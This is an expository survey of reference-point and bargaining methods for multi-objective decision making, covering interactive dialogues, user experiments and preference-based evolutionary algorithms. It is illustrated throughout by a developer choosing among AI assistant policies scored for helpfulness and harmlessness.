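Suppose the developer's current assistant scores 60 and 40, and both colleagues want to improve on it. B exceeds these scores by 20 and 10 points, and C by 2 and 22. Dividing each gain by the distance from the current score to the ideal, 35 for the first score and 55 for the second, gives two ratios for each policy. The smaller ratio is 0.18 for B and 0.06 for C, so the rule selects B. If there were no current assistant, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would select C.

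The disagreement point and the reference outcome can also switch roles. *A Tale of Two Bargaining Solutions* (2015) compares Gupta and Livne's rule with the tempered aspirations rule, which measures gains from d but limits each party's aspiration to the best it could get while the others keep at least their reference levels. If the current assistant scored 55 for helpfulness and 45 for harmlessness, the aspirations would be 80 and 62. B's smaller share would be 0.71 and C's 0.70, so the tempered aspirations rule would select B, while Gupta and Livne's would select C.

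Each colleague therefore has a reason to argue for a different rule. Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation over $5 million in savings with a partner 2,000 times larger. He warns that when two ways of framing a division give different answers, each side will pick the one that favours it. Agreeing on the rule before anyone has seen the scores would help prevent this. *A Tale of Two Bargaining Solutions* cites ten experimental papers that found that reference points influence negotiated agreements, but these findings don't show which rule is fair.

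### Axioms for distance to a target

Bargaining rules usually start from a bad outcome and work up, while compromise programming starts from the ideal and works down. In *An Axiomatization of the Euclidean Compromise Solution*, Voorneveld and van den Nouweland discuss this duality and find six axioms that single out the option with the smallest straight-line distance from the ideal. These include Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence when the ideal stays fixed. The distinctive axiom concerns scales and conflicts with scale invariance.

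On a front where the two shortfalls from the ideal always add up to 60, the point closest to the ideal has shortfalls of 30 and 30. If helpfulness is recorded in units half as large, every helpfulness number doubles, and the rule instead selects the point with shortfalls of 12 for helpfulness and 48 for harmlessness in the original units. The axiom requires exactly this shift, so anyone who adopts the rule has to defend the units as well.

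Rubinstein and Zhou used an arbitrary fixed point e as the target instead of the ideal. They proved that on convex sets, independence and a strong form of symmetry leave only one rule, which selects the option closest to e. Like goal programming, this rule selects the target if it is available, even when better options exist. They deliberately left out Pareto optimality. In their examples, choosing a site near an agreed location and revising a belief, more is not better. For the assistants, Pareto optimality is the axiom that separates an achievement function from a distance.

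### Groups that agree on goals

Real groups have several people who each care about several objectives. Wierzbicki suspected that such groups discuss and agree on goals before anything else, and do not try to balance their preferences. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions*, turned this into a procedure. Each member k states a full reference point rᵏ. The software averages these points, finds the Pareto-optimal outcome q for the average, and shows the group q along with the outcome each member's own point would produce. Every member then concedes by moving towards q:

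new rᵏ = rᵏ + αₖ(q − rᵏ), with β ≤ αₖ ≤ 1.

The number β is the smallest concession allowed, and the group sets it beforehand. The steps repeat until the reference points meet.

Suppose one colleague asks for (85, 40) and another for (50, 75). The prototype function selects B for the first point and D for the second. For their average, (67.5, 57.5), it selects C. If both colleagues move their points halfway to C, the points become (73.5, 51) and (56, 68.5). After another such round, the function selects C for both points. The colleagues reach this agreement without having to say how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth.

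Members can also gain by exaggerating. If the first colleague had asked for (95, 30), the average would have been (72.5, 52.5), which selects B. The second could respond by asking for (40, 85), which brings the selection back to C, but then neither colleague's levels would describe what they want. Wierzbicki, who saw part of the problem, expected deadlocks in which a member felt disadvantaged by their modest opening demands. He suggested restarting with new levels or calling in a mediator, but a restart would lead everyone to open with higher demands.

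With three or more members, using a median limits how far one member can shift the result by exaggerating. The prototype's selection here depends only on the gap between the two levels, so the group could use the median gap. Suppose a third colleague asks for (65, 60). The gaps are then 45, −25 and 5, and the median of 5 selects C. Raising the first gap from 45 to 65 leaves the median at 5 but raises the average from about 8 to 15, which would select B. For two parties, *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) proposes a procedure in which they take turns offering sets of alternatives for the other to choose from. This procedure leads to an efficient compromise even when both play strategically.

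Wierzbicki identified a harder deadlock, in which a member objects to equal weight because they could get more by acting alone. If that member will still cooperate, the software lets them make their own decisions, treats the level they reach as guaranteed and improves the result for the others. If the member refuses to cooperate, the software plays against them to show how much they could lose. He conceded that this has only psychological value. He proved convergence only for a modified version of the procedure and a convex set, so the quick agreement on C is not guaranteed in general.

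Once the group's levels are attainable, someone has to divide the surplus. Wierzbicki described a function that multiplies the parties' gains over the reference point, as Nash's solution does with gains over the disagreement point. With reference levels of (45, 45), the product is 289 for C and 175 for each of B and D. Another version maximises the total gain while guaranteeing each party a minimum share of it. Wierzbicki thought the precise meaning of fairness mattered little because members could still change their levels, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a group that meets only once.

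*Multiple Objective Mathematical Programming with Respect to Multiple Decision-Makers* finds that with more than two objectives, a solution that wins a majority vote exists only under strong symmetry conditions.

### One value function or a preference in progress

A utility theorist can object to all of these rules. A coherent agent can rank any two outcomes and doesn't change that ranking when other options are added or removed. One value function v then describes the agent's preferences, and the right choice is the option with the highest v. A developer who asks for (70, 70) gets C, and one who asks for (85, 40) gets B, but the same person cannot consistently prefer C to B and B to C. If the requested levels are only evidence about v, it would be better to estimate v directly, since the developer could also use it to choose among the next set of assistants. A developer who switched from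 B to C and back as the requested levels changed would also pay for two releases and end up with the original assistant.

Wierzbicki replied that the decision maker may not have such a function at the start. He cited experiments in which attempts to identify people's utility functions did not match the theory, and he used the achievement function only to approximate preferences locally while the person learned what was possible. On this view, a reference point works like a search query. Someone who asks for (85, 40), sees B and then asks for more harmlessness is not being inconsistent, because they have learned something in between.

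The two positions are closer than they appear. With fixed levels and scales, the prototype ranks every outcome consistently, so each round of the dialogue is coherent in the utility theorist's sense. Only the request changes between rounds. The two sides disagree about whether that change reflects learning or just the influence of the starting point and the menu, and the experiments that de Clippel and Eliaz discuss show that menus do influence people. Wierzbicki thought that asking whether the dialogue ends at the maximum of a utility function would only confuse the issue, but he dismissed the question too quickly, because there is a simple test. If the same developer starts from (85, 40) one week and (50, 75) another and ends at C both times, a stable preference plausibly explains the result. If they end at B and then at D, the procedure has shaped the result.

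The objection is therefore strongest against a reference point that someone states once and never reviews, and against scales that change with the set of options. It is weaker when the developer has compared B and C directly and still wants C. That is a preference between two known outcomes, so any value function estimated for the developer would have to rank C above B.

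## Revising the reference point in dialogue, and how people fare at it

A developer can compare B with C only after seeing both. The six assistants are already in a table, but when every option takes a long calculation or a training run, the decision maker has to discover the options a few at a time. Wierzbicki designed his method for this situation, as a dialogue with five steps:

1. The decision maker states a reference point, usually after seeing the ideal point and an estimate of the nadir.
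2. The software maximises the achievement function and shows the selected option.
3. The software measures the straight-line distance between the reference point and that option. It then shifts one level at a time by that distance and finds an option for each shifted point.
4. The decision maker compares the results and stops if one of them is good enough.
5. Otherwise the decision maker states a new reference point, and the software returns to step 2.

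Suppose the developer starts with an ambitious request for 90 and 70. The prototype achievement function, with ε = 0.01, gives these results over two rounds:

| Step | Reference point | Selected assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | (90, 70) | B |
| Helpfulness level lowered by 22.4 | (67.6, 70) | C |
| Harmlessness level lowered by 22.4 | (90, 47.6) | B |
| Round 2 | (70, 65) | C |
| Helpfulness level lowered by 8.5 | (61.5, 65) | C |
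| Harmlessness level lowered by 8.5 | (70, 56.5) | B |

In the first round, B falls short of the request by 10 points on helpfulness and 20 on harmlessness, so the developer learns that the request was far out of reach. One of the shifted points also yields C, which is 18 points less helpful than B and 12 points more harmless. The developer decides that a harmlessness score of 50 is too low and asks for (70, 65). The software now selects C, and the shifted points again yield only B and C. The developer still prefers C and stops.

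The shifts were smaller in the second round because the reference point was closer to the front. Moving the point closer therefore gives a finer picture of a smaller area. In such dialogues, people often first learn what is possible and then refine a choice. Wierzbicki expected decision makers to learn so much that he let them change even the list of objectives along the way.

The procedure does not test whether the developer stopped too early. D appeared in neither round, so a developer who would have preferred D to C would not have found out.

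### An early test on Finnish forestry

Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980), in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, tried the dialogue on a model of Finland's forests and wood industry. The model had 20 objectives, two for each of ten periods. These were the profit of the wood-processing industry and the income that forestry earned by selling it wood. The two sides conflicted mainly over the price of raw wood, which determines how they share the income. The full model had 712 rows and 913 columns.

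A reference point was therefore a pair of curves over time, one for each side's income. The researchers tried eight pairs, and in most cases the software returned curves of the same shape, shifted up or down, as expected from a function built on the smallest surplus. In two cases the result had a very large spike in one period. The researchers suspected that several very different plans had tied, because the early periods can determine the smallest surplus and leave the later ones open. Their software used ε = 0, so it had no rule for choosing among tied plans.

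They also tested a setting that gives the total surplus more influence when the reference point is attainable. With a reference point of zero on all 20 objectives, the lowest value of the setting produced a surplus of 2.7 on each. The highest value they tried cut the guaranteed surplus to 1.2. Even a small increase in the setting produced a very high spike in forestry's income at the end, which a planner who asked for steady incomes would probably not have wanted.

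In the first of two further experiments on the dialogue, the software treated each revision as evidence of what the person preferred and kept only options that some weighted sum consistent with that evidence would select. The researchers proposed deleting the oldest statements if they contradicted later ones, to allow for the person learning during the dialogue. Using this evidence made no difference for the first three reference points but usually changed the result after that. Some of the new results looked better to the researchers but followed the requested curves less closely, so they suggested computing results both with and without this evidence.

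In the second experiment, the software forced the dialogue to converge by keeping each new reference point close to the last option. When the permitted distance was a fixed share of the previous distance, the options practically stopped changing after the second round, which Kallio and colleagues thought too fast for many applications. Halving an absolute limit on the distance each round left the user more control. They warned that the final option need not be the best under any utility function, because convergence was forced without properly accounting for preferences.

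Kallio and colleagues judged the approach very satisfactory overall, partly because the idea is simple. Their test supports this judgment for the computation, but it doesn't show that planners make better decisions with the approach, because the researchers made up the reference points and assumed the preferences behind them.

### How changing one level moves the others

Slow computers got in the way of the dialogue. *The Reference Point Optimization Approach* (Lewandowski and Grauer, 1982) described a program called DIDASS that took five to ten minutes of computing time per session on a 150 by 100 model. A user could wait that long and then see immediately that the new reference point was a bad idea, so the program first estimated the result by treating the front near the last option as flat.

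Let Δr be the change in the reference point, w the old reference point minus the old option, and μ the local trade-off rates, which the software gets from the previous solution. The estimated change in the selected option is

Δf = Δr − w (μ · Δr) / (μ · w).

When the shortfall is the same on every objective, which is what maximising the smallest surplus tends to produce, the formula becomes simpler. Each objective changes by the amount requested for it, minus a common amount

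t = Σᵢ μᵢΔrᵢ / Σᵢ μᵢ.

Suppose the assistants formed a smooth range, and near the current one, gaining one point of harmlessness meant losing two points of helpfulness. The rates are then 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. If the developer raises the helpfulness level by 3, t is 1, so helpfulness rises by 2 and harmlessness falls by 1.

With more objectives, the common amount spreads the loss across all the others when the developer raises one level, even if the developer would rather sacrifice only one of them. If speed is added as a third objective and all the rates are 1, raising the helpfulness level by 3 adds 2 points of helpfulness and takes 1 point each from harmlessness and speed. A developer who wanted only speed to fall would have to lower the speed level by 3 at the same time, which changes helpfulness by 3, harmlessness by 0 and speed by −3. The developer has to use the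 levels to tell the software which objective to sacrifice.

The flat estimate can also be clearly wrong when the front bends away from it. Lewandowski and Grauer proposed instead that the software move gradually from the old reference point to the new one, prompting the user along the way to confirm that the direction is acceptable. The user can then cancel a bad request early. However, many existing optimisation programs could not do this without changes to their source code.

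### What other methods ask the decision maker for

Researchers have developed many other dialogues. Luque and colleagues divide those built on achievement functions into two groups, according to whether the decision maker gives a level for each objective or sorts the objectives into classes, such as those to improve and those that may get worse. The main methods differ as follows:

| Method | The decision maker states | The software returns |
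|---|---|---|
| STEM | which objectives may get worse, and by how much | one new compromise |
| Satisficing trade-off method | aspiration levels | one option |
| GUESS | a level for each objective | one option |
| Reference direction | aspiration levels | a path of options leading towards them |
| Light beam search | a reference point and how large a difference matters | one option and its close neighbours |
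| NIMBUS | a class for each objective | one or more options |
| NAUTILUS | which improvements matter most | a point better on every objective than the last |

STEM, a 1971 method, starts from a compromise close to the ideal point. The decision maker then relaxes one or more objectives, which progressively shrinks the set of possible options (Ceyhan, 2026, *ParetoChat*). For the six assistants, the first compromise is C. If the developer lets harmlessness fall by 12 points, the software finds B, but if they allow only 11, it returns C again because B's harmlessness is just below the limit. The shrinking set also makes it hard to change direction. After moving to B, a developer who wants to consider D has to start again, because the search now excludes anything less helpful than C.

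Hirotaka Nakayama's satisficing trade-off method and John Buchanan's GUESS both use aspiration levels, but they measure from opposite ends. In the formula that Misitano, in *Explainable MOO*, gives for Nakayama's method, the divisor is the distance from a point slightly above the ideal to the aspiration level. This is the scaling that selected A for the reference point (85, 40). GUESS looks at how much of the requested gain over the nadir nᵢ each option delivers:

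maximise minᵢ (fᵢ(x) − nᵢ) / (rᵢ − nᵢ).

For (85, 40), GUESS gives 0 for A and 0.92 for B, so a developer who switched from Nakayama's program to GUESS would get B without changing any levels. GUESS also has no small added sum, so it may return an option that is only weakly Pareto optimal.

In *On scalarizing functions in multiobjective optimization* (2002), Miettinen and Mäkelä compared the theoretical properties and numerical behaviour of functions of this kind, including Wierzbicki's and those used in STEM, Nakayama's method, GUESS and NIMBUS. Since the functions can disagree as much as they do at (85, 40), one practical answer is to run several on the same request and show the decision maker all the results, as later versions of NIMBUS do.

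Pekka Korhonen and Jukka Laakso's reference direction method shows the options on the way to the requested levels as well as the one at the end. Suppose the developer currently has B and asks for (50, 80). If the reference point moves there in one step, the software returns D. If it moves gradually from (80, 50), the software returns B for the first 9 points of the move, C for the next 12 and D after that, so the developer sees C and can stop there.

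Light beam search instead explores options near the selected one. The decision maker specifies the smallest difference that matters and the largest acceptable loss. The software then shows nearby options that differ enough to matter without exceeding that loss. A developer who has selected C and rejects any loss above 15 points might see B and D, but not A or E.

In NIMBUS, the decision maker starts from an existing option and puts each objective in one of five classes: it should improve, improve up to a stated level, stay the same, get no worse than a stated bound, or change freely. At least one objective must improve and at least one must be allowed to get worse. *Comparative evaluation of some interactive reference point-based methods for multi-objective optimisation* (1999) presents NIMBUS as a method for problems whose objectives may not vary smoothly, which had few efficient interactive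 methods. Starting from B, the developer could ask for harmlessness to rise to 60 and let helpfulness fall as low as 60. The software would then find C. If the developer set the helpfulness bound at 65 instead, the software would find nothing better than B.

The classes require the developer to say which objectives should get worse. This avoids the earlier problem in which raising the level for speed took points from both other objectives. But it also makes every move from a Pareto-optimal option feel like a loss. People often mind losses more than they value equal gains, so they may stay near the starting option for that reason alone.

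NAUTILUS avoids visible losses by starting from the nadir, here (20, 20). Suppose the developer plans three steps and first heads for C. The first step reaches (34, 34), a gain of 14 on both objectives. No assistant has those scores, but the developer can still choose one that is at least that good on both. The step rules out A and E, leaving B, C and D. If the developer then turns towards B, the second step reaches (57, 42), which also rules out D.

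Every step is a gain, but it still involves a sacrifice because it leaves fewer options. This kind of sacrifice may be easier to accept, but it is also easier to overlook. The software should therefore show the best value still reachable on each objective after each step. At (34, 34), that value is 80 for both objectives, down from 95.

### Explaining a result and putting a request into words

A person who gets a disappointing option needs to know which level to change. The tool R-XIMO helps by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among its contributors, which here are the levels. It treats the reference-point method as a black box, replaces some of the stated levels with other values and records how the selected option changes. A square table then shows the effect of each level on each objective. If the person wants to improve one objective,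 the tool uses the table to suggest which other objective to compromise on.

The calculation is short for the developer who asked for (90, 70) and got B. Take the midpoint of the ranges, (57.5, 57.5), as the baseline that stands in for a missing level. The baseline selects C. Changing only the helpfulness level to 90 selects B, and changing only the harmlessness level to 70 selects D. Averaging each level's effect over the two orders in which the developer could introduce them gives:

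| Stated level | Effect on helpfulness | Effect on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness level of 90 | +24 | −21 |
| Harmlessness level of 70 | −6 | +9 |
| Total change from C to B | +18 | −12 |

So the helpfulness level causes the low harmlessness score. A developer who wants more harmlessness should lower the helpfulness level, as the developer in the two rounds did by asking for (70, 65). This is fairly obvious with two objectives, but the advice is more useful with five or six, where a person can't easily tell which level is limiting the score they want to raise.

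The size of the effects depends on the baseline, though. With a baseline of (20, 20), the effect of the helpfulness level on harmlessness becomes −36 instead of −21. The advice is the same in both cases, but the developer shouldn't read either number as the amount of harmlessness they would recover by dropping the request. The R-XIMO paper reports a trial with a real decision maker on a Finnish forest management problem and concludes that the method produces sound explanations, which is a separate question from whether people reach better options with it.

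Luque and colleagues also suggest that the software show the decision maker the equivalent reference points before asking for a new one, since these would only return the same option.

Some people would rather not give numbers. Ceyhan's ParetoChat uses a language model to turn requests such as "a bit safer than the last one" into levels or weights for an ordinary optimiser, and shows the user how it translated the request. In a trial on past orders from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, the model sometimes translated preferences wrongly, and Ceyhan concluded that users need to see the numbers and be able to correct them. In simulations with a second language model as the decision maker, ParetoChat needed fewer options than the reference point method or NIMBUS, but its results were less consistent in quality.

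### Does the starting point decide the result?

The same person may end up choosing different options in two dialogues that start from different reference points. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, where people settle on an early value and adjust too little from it.

Buchanan and Corner tested for anchoring, the influence of the starting point on the final choice, in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997). Their subjects solved a problem with three objectives using one of two interactive methods. In the Zionts–Wallenius method, the person judges pairs of options, and the software infers weights from the answers and proposes an improvement. In the other, people searched freely. The starting point influenced the final choice in the Zionts–Wallenius method, but its effect in free search was not statistically significant.

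Buchanan and Corner suggested that the structure of a method determines how strongly it anchors people. That seems plausible, because someone who searches freely can jump to a distant part of the front, while someone answering a series of comparisons moves on from wherever the series began. A reference-point dialogue resembles free search, since the decision maker can state any levels at any time. This is only mildly reassuring, because an effect that fails to reach significance may still exist, and people who are free to jump may not do so, as with the developer who began with (90, 70) and saw only B and C.

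Asking people for weights instead of a reference point doesn't remove anchoring bias. Rezaei (2020), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, found it among university students who used SMART and Swing, two standard procedures for stating weights and values.

A developer can reduce the risk with little extra work by running a second dialogue that starts on the other side of the chosen policy. If the first dialogue started from (90, 70) and settled on C, the second could start from (50, 90), which selects D. If the developer still ends at C, they have at least compared it with options on both sides.

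### Experiments with people

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared interactive methods by having people, usually students, try them and asking about effort, satisfaction and how well each method captured their preferences. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021) surveyed this work in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* and found that nobody could repeat most of the older experiments, because the researchers had left out essentials such as the questions they asked. The reports of two more recent experiments include the questions.

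In the first, 16 students and researchers in Finland acted as a policymaker balancing the country's social, economic and environmental indicators. Each used both Wierzbicki's reference point method and NIMBUS, in random order, and rated them on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants found it equally easy to give preferences in both (6.0). The reference point method scored lower for the mental activity it required (3.8 against 4.9), and NIMBUS scored higher for how well participants felt they could express their preferences (6.0 against 5.3), but neither difference was statistically significant.

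The differences were clearer when participants compared the two methods directly. Nine called the reference point method easier to use, mostly because it needs only one kind of input. But 13 said they had learned more about the problem with NIMBUS, compared with 3 for the reference point method. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. Thirteen also said they would rather use NIMBUS again.

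Two participants preferred their result from the reference point method because it let them keep values they had chosen beforehand. The researchers interpreted this as anchoring, but the participants' answers are equally consistent with a firm preference.

The second experiment was much larger, with 164 economics and business students at the University of Málaga, averaging 19 years old. They worked on a problem with the same three kinds of objective. Each used one method: 56 used the reference point method, 44 used NIMBUS and 64 used E-NAUTILUS, a version of NAUTILUS in which the person picks from several improved points at each step. The table shows some of their average ratings, again from 1 to 7. The last column gives the probability of differences this large if the method had no effect.

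| Statement | Reference point | NIMBUS | E-NAUTILUS | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving preferences was easy | 5.13 | 5.25 | 5.52 | 0.16 |
| The first results reflected my preferences | 4.05 | 5.34 | 4.97 | 0.0004 |
| I had to work hard | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.84 | 0.01 |
| I felt tired | 4.25 | 4.34 | 2.95 | 0.0001 |
| I felt frustrated | 3.92 | 4.22 | 3.51 | 0.12 |
| I think my solution is the best one | 4.28 | 5.05 | 4.33 | 0.04 |
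| I am satisfied with my solution | 4.81 | 5.68 | 5.14 | 0.007 |

The reference point method did not rank first on any of these statements. E-NAUTILUS was the least tiring, although its users took the longest, about 16 minutes on average against 14 for each of the other two methods. NIMBUS users were the most satisfied with the result, even though 43 per cent had restarted at least once, compared with 18 per cent for the reference point method and 9 per cent for E-NAUTILUS. When asked why they had stopped, 16 of the 56 users of the reference point method described some kind of failure, such as not reaching a satisfactory compromise, compared with 4 of the 44 NIMBUS users.

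This complicates Wierzbicki's argument that people naturally think in goals. The students had little trouble stating levels, but they had difficulty when the results didn't look like what they had asked for. One complained that the program did not work well because "I couldn't change the results". Several reference points can lead to the same option, so a person who raises all the levels together may see no change and conclude that the software is broken. The experiment doesn't show that this happened to that student, but a warning about equivalent points would prevent this kind of problem.

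The methods also differ in what users can request. A user of the reference point method can ask for the best value on every objective, and the software will return something much worse. A NIMBUS user starts from an existing option and has to accept a loss on at least one objective, so the request is more likely to be realistic. A low score for reflecting preferences may therefore depend as much on how ambitious the request was as on how well the software followed it.

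The comparison has other weaknesses. The three groups worked in separate sessions, so anything unusual about one session would affect the results for that group's method. The statistical test compares all three methods at once, so it doesn't show which pair differs. The researchers made 30 such comparisons, and 13 passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. Chance would account for one or two, so the overall pattern is probably real, but the weaker results, such as the one for "best solution", deserve less trust.

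The results also depend on who takes part. The participants in Finland, who all had degrees, found the reference point method less demanding than NIMBUS, while the students in Málaga gave the two nearly the same score for mental activity. Neither group was affected by the outcome. Wierzbicki noted that the usual users of such software are analysts and advisers who prepare decisions for someone else.

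The researchers in Málaga concluded that a method like E-NAUTILUS suits the learning phase and one like NIMBUS suits the final choice. Given the ratings, this combination is worth trying, but no participant used the two methods in sequence.

### What satisfaction ratings can show

Each participant had their own preferences, so nobody could mark a final solution as right or wrong. That doesn't matter for some questions. People's own reports are the best evidence available of whether a method tired them, and a method they dislike will not get used. Their ratings of the chosen solution are harder to interpret.

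Suppose a developer would rank D first, then C, then B, if they saw all three. After the two rounds from (90, 70) they would release C and could sincerely rate it 7 out of 7, because they never saw D. Anchoring can also make ratings too high, since a person who has barely moved from the starting point may be entirely content there. Ratings can also be too low, because someone who has explored widely and learned that (90, 70) is impossible may be less happy with the best available assistant than someone who asked for little and got it.

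Answers can also conflict within one experiment. When the students in Málaga described in their own words how the result compared with what they had imagined, 7 of the 56 who used the reference point method called it similar, against 17 of 44 for NIMBUS and 26 of 64 for E-NAUTILUS. But the methods differed little when the students rated the same similarity from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.15, 3.15 and 3.27 respectively.

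A choice between two known results is better evidence than a rating of one. The experiment in Finland allowed such a choice because every participant finished with one solution from NIMBUS and one from the reference point method. Ten preferred the NIMBUS solution and six preferred the other, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven almost half the time. The participants also knew which method had produced which solution, so their opinion of the methods may have affected their choice. A fairer test would hide the labels and add a few solutions that neither dialogue had found. If people often switched to one of those, the dialogues would have missed something they wanted.

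Researchers can create a correct answer by giving the decision maker a formula to maximise. Ceyhan did this with the simulated decision maker, whose hidden value function scored every result. Researchers could also give human participants a formula and pay them according to their score. That would show how efficiently people can steer each method towards a known goal, but not how well each method helps them when they are still working out what they want.

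## Stating the reference point before or after the search

In each round of a reference-point dialogue, the software must find an option before the decision maker can react to it. When this search takes a lot of computation, the developer can search for the whole Pareto front first and state levels afterwards, or state the levels first and search only near them. Tanabe gives two reasons to state the levels first. Part of the front is usually easier to find than all of it, especially with many objectives, and the decision maker has fewer irrelevant options to examine. Experiments support the first reason only under certain conditions.

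### How a reference point enters an evolutionary search

Most of these experiments use evolutionary algorithms, which start with a population of random candidates. In each generation, the algorithm combines and randomly alters some of them, pools the new candidates with the old ones, and keeps the best. With several objectives, it needs a rule for ranking candidates. NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm, sorts the pool into layers. The first layer holds every candidate that no other dominates, the second holds those that only members of the first dominate, and so on. NSGA-II fills the next generation one layer at a time, starting with the first. If a whole layer doesn't fit, it keeps the candidates in that layer with the most space around them, which spreads the population along the front.

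If the pool were the six assistants and there were room for four, NSGA-II would keep A, B, D and E. It would drop F because F is in the second layer, and C because C is in the most crowded part of the first. This selection makes sense for mapping the front, but not for a developer who has already asked for (70, 70).

Deb and colleagues' R-NSGA-II changes only NSGA-II's tie-breaker. When a layer has more candidates than there are places left, it keeps those closest to the reference point, by straight-line distance after dividing each objective by its current range. With a reference point of (70, 70) and three places, it keeps B, C and D. Dominance still comes first, so F cannot displace C even when the reference point is (60, 58), which F matches exactly. A related algorithm, r-NSGA-II, uses distance in its definition of dominance. When neither of two candidates dominates the other, it treats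 one as dominating if that one is closer to the reference point by more than a set margin.

Another rule, g-dominance, ranks candidates that meet all the levels or none of them above candidates that meet only some. For (70, 70), C and F meet neither level, so they come first, and C ranks above F because it dominates F. But for (70, 60), C meets the harmlessness level and F meets neither, so F ranks above C. Ruiz, Saborido and Luque note in *A Preference-based Evolutionary Algorithm for Multiobjective Optimization* that g-dominance can rank a dominated option higher in this way. The rule also gives no guidance for (85, 40), because every assistant meets exactly one of those levels.

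An achievement function with the small added sum never ranks a dominated candidate above the one that dominates it. Thiele and colleagues used such a function in PBEA, a modified version of the algorithm IBEA. IBEA scores a candidate by how much the others would have to improve to match it. PBEA adjusts these scores with the achievement function to favour candidates that suit the reference point. The user has to choose how strongly to favour them, and there is no general rule for this choice.

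WASF-GA, Ruiz and colleagues' algorithm, keeps the reference point fixed and applies the achievement function with many sets of weights. The best candidate for each set goes into the first layer, the next best into the second, and so on. Suppose the reference point is (70, 70) and there are three sets of weights, of which the first is equal, the second triples the weight on helpfulness and the third triples the weight on harmlessness. The first layer then contains C, B and D, so the developer also sees which candidates would be best under other priorities. WASF-GA beat the other algorithms in most of Ruiz and colleagues' tests, but the score measured coverage of the region they had designed WASF-GA to cover.

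### The 2019 comparison

*Does Preference Always Help?* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tests whether using a reference point to guide the search improves the result. It compares three ordinary algorithms, NSGA-III, IBEA and MOEA/D, with six that use a reference point. Four of these are R-NSGA-II, r-NSGA-II, PBEA and g-NSGA-II (NSGA-II with g-dominance). The other two build on MOEA/D, which solves many weighted Chebyshev problems at once. MOEA/D-NUMS shifts the weights towards the reference point before the search, while RMEAD2 keeps adjusting them during the search.

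The test problems came from two standard collections of mathematical functions, ZDT and DTLZ. The ZDT problems have two objectives, and the researchers gave the DTLZ problems between 3 and 10. The fronts included linear, convex, concave and disconnected ones. For each problem, the researchers placed three reference points near the middle of the front and three near one end. Each group had one point on the front, one that no solution could reach and one that solutions could surpass. Every algorithm ran 31 times.

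They scored the final populations in two ways. The first score was the best achievement value of any single candidate. The second was the population's coverage of the part of the front near the reference point, measured with R-IGD and R-HV. A developer who will release one assistant should care most about the first score. Coverage matters if they also want alternatives to compare.

In the study, aiming the search at a reference point often did no better than an ordinary search when there were two objectives. The ordinary searches, NSGA-III and MOEA/D, easily covered the whole front, including the part near the reference point, while some aimed populations ended up slightly to one side of the point. Aiming did help to find the best single candidate. With more objectives, the ordinary populations had to spread over a much larger front, so fewer candidates fell near the reference point and the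 advantage of aiming grew.

The second question was how best to use the reference point. MOEA/D-NUMS, PBEA and R-NSGA-II did best, although they build on three different ordinary algorithms. In most cases, g-NSGA-II and RMEAD2 did worse than algorithms that ignored the reference point. With ten objectives, there are 1,024 combinations of levels a candidate can meet or miss, and the g-dominance rule in g-NSGA-II gives priority to only two of them, so it seldom guides the search. If the reference point lies exactly on the front, g-NSGA-II discards everything except that point. RMEAD2 adjusts its weights to a population that is still moving, which can mislead the search.

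MOEA/D-NUMS, the best algorithm, rarely found the end of the front when the reference point was near that end. Its lead should also be interpreted with care, because the algorithm minimises nearly the same function as the first score, and Li had helped to develop both the algorithm and the coverage measures.

The third question was how the methods handle a badly placed reference point. On a two-objective problem, the researchers tried one point far out of reach and one far too easy to reach. R-NSGA-II and PBEA handled both. The populations of r-NSGA-II and MOEA/D-NUMS partly missed the relevant region, and g-NSGA-II covered nearly the whole front. On a three-objective problem, they placed the point beyond the ideal, as someone who wants the best of everything might. Only MOEA/D-NUMS behaved as expected. PBEA and g-NSGA-II spread out almost as if they had no reference point, and the other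 three moved to an edge of the front. This is a serious problem in practice because people who don't yet know what is possible are likely to ask for too much.

### Revising the point during the search

The fourth question was whether revising the levels helps. The researchers used stock-market data on 58 companies listed in Shenzhen. The objectives were high expected return, low variance and high skewness, which favours rare large gains over rare large losses. An imaginary investor stated levels three times over about 60 generations.

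The investor's first reference point was far too ambitious, and the algorithms that used it found much the same portfolios as the ordinary algorithms. After the investor set a more realistic one, R-NSGA-II and PBEA found portfolios much closer to it. Some of these beat the reference point on every objective, so the investor asked for more on some objectives, and both algorithms ended with portfolios close to the new levels. Their coverage scores jumped after the second reference point was set, but Li and colleagues point out that this was partly because the scoring also used that point.

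Revising the reference point didn't help every algorithm. In the last round, MOEA/D-NUMS did worse than the ordinary NSGA-III and IBEA, probably because the objectives had very different scales and MOEA/D-NUMS does not rescale them. By then, NSGA-III and IBEA had approximated the front well and were competitive with R-NSGA-II and PBEA. In a second test with five objectives, R-NSGA-II and PBEA again finished close to the reference point, while MOEA/D-NUMS's results hardly changed when the reference point was revised.

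These tests show that a search can recover from a bad first request if the decision maker can correct it. But the researchers chose the investor's levels themselves, so the tests don't show that people would make the right corrections.

### Which part of the front is the search aiming at?

The aimed algorithms were also looking for different things. Tanabe and Li (2023), in *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*, found three definitions of the "region of interest", the part of the front that a reference point picks out. If the first two regions are kept small, the definitions give these results for the assistants:

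| Region of interest | (70, 70) | (110, 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Around the Pareto-optimal option nearest to the point | C | B and D |
| Around the option with the best achievement value | C | C |
| All Pareto-optimal options that meet every level or, if none does, all that meet no level | C | A, B, C, D and E |

A developer might enter 110 for both scores to mean "as high as possible". The straight-line distance to (110, 110) is 67.1 points from B and D and 67.9 from C. Options at equal distance from a reference point lie on a circle around it, and a large circle is almost straight near the front. Choosing the nearest option for a very ambitious request is therefore like using a weighted sum, and it misses C for the same reason.

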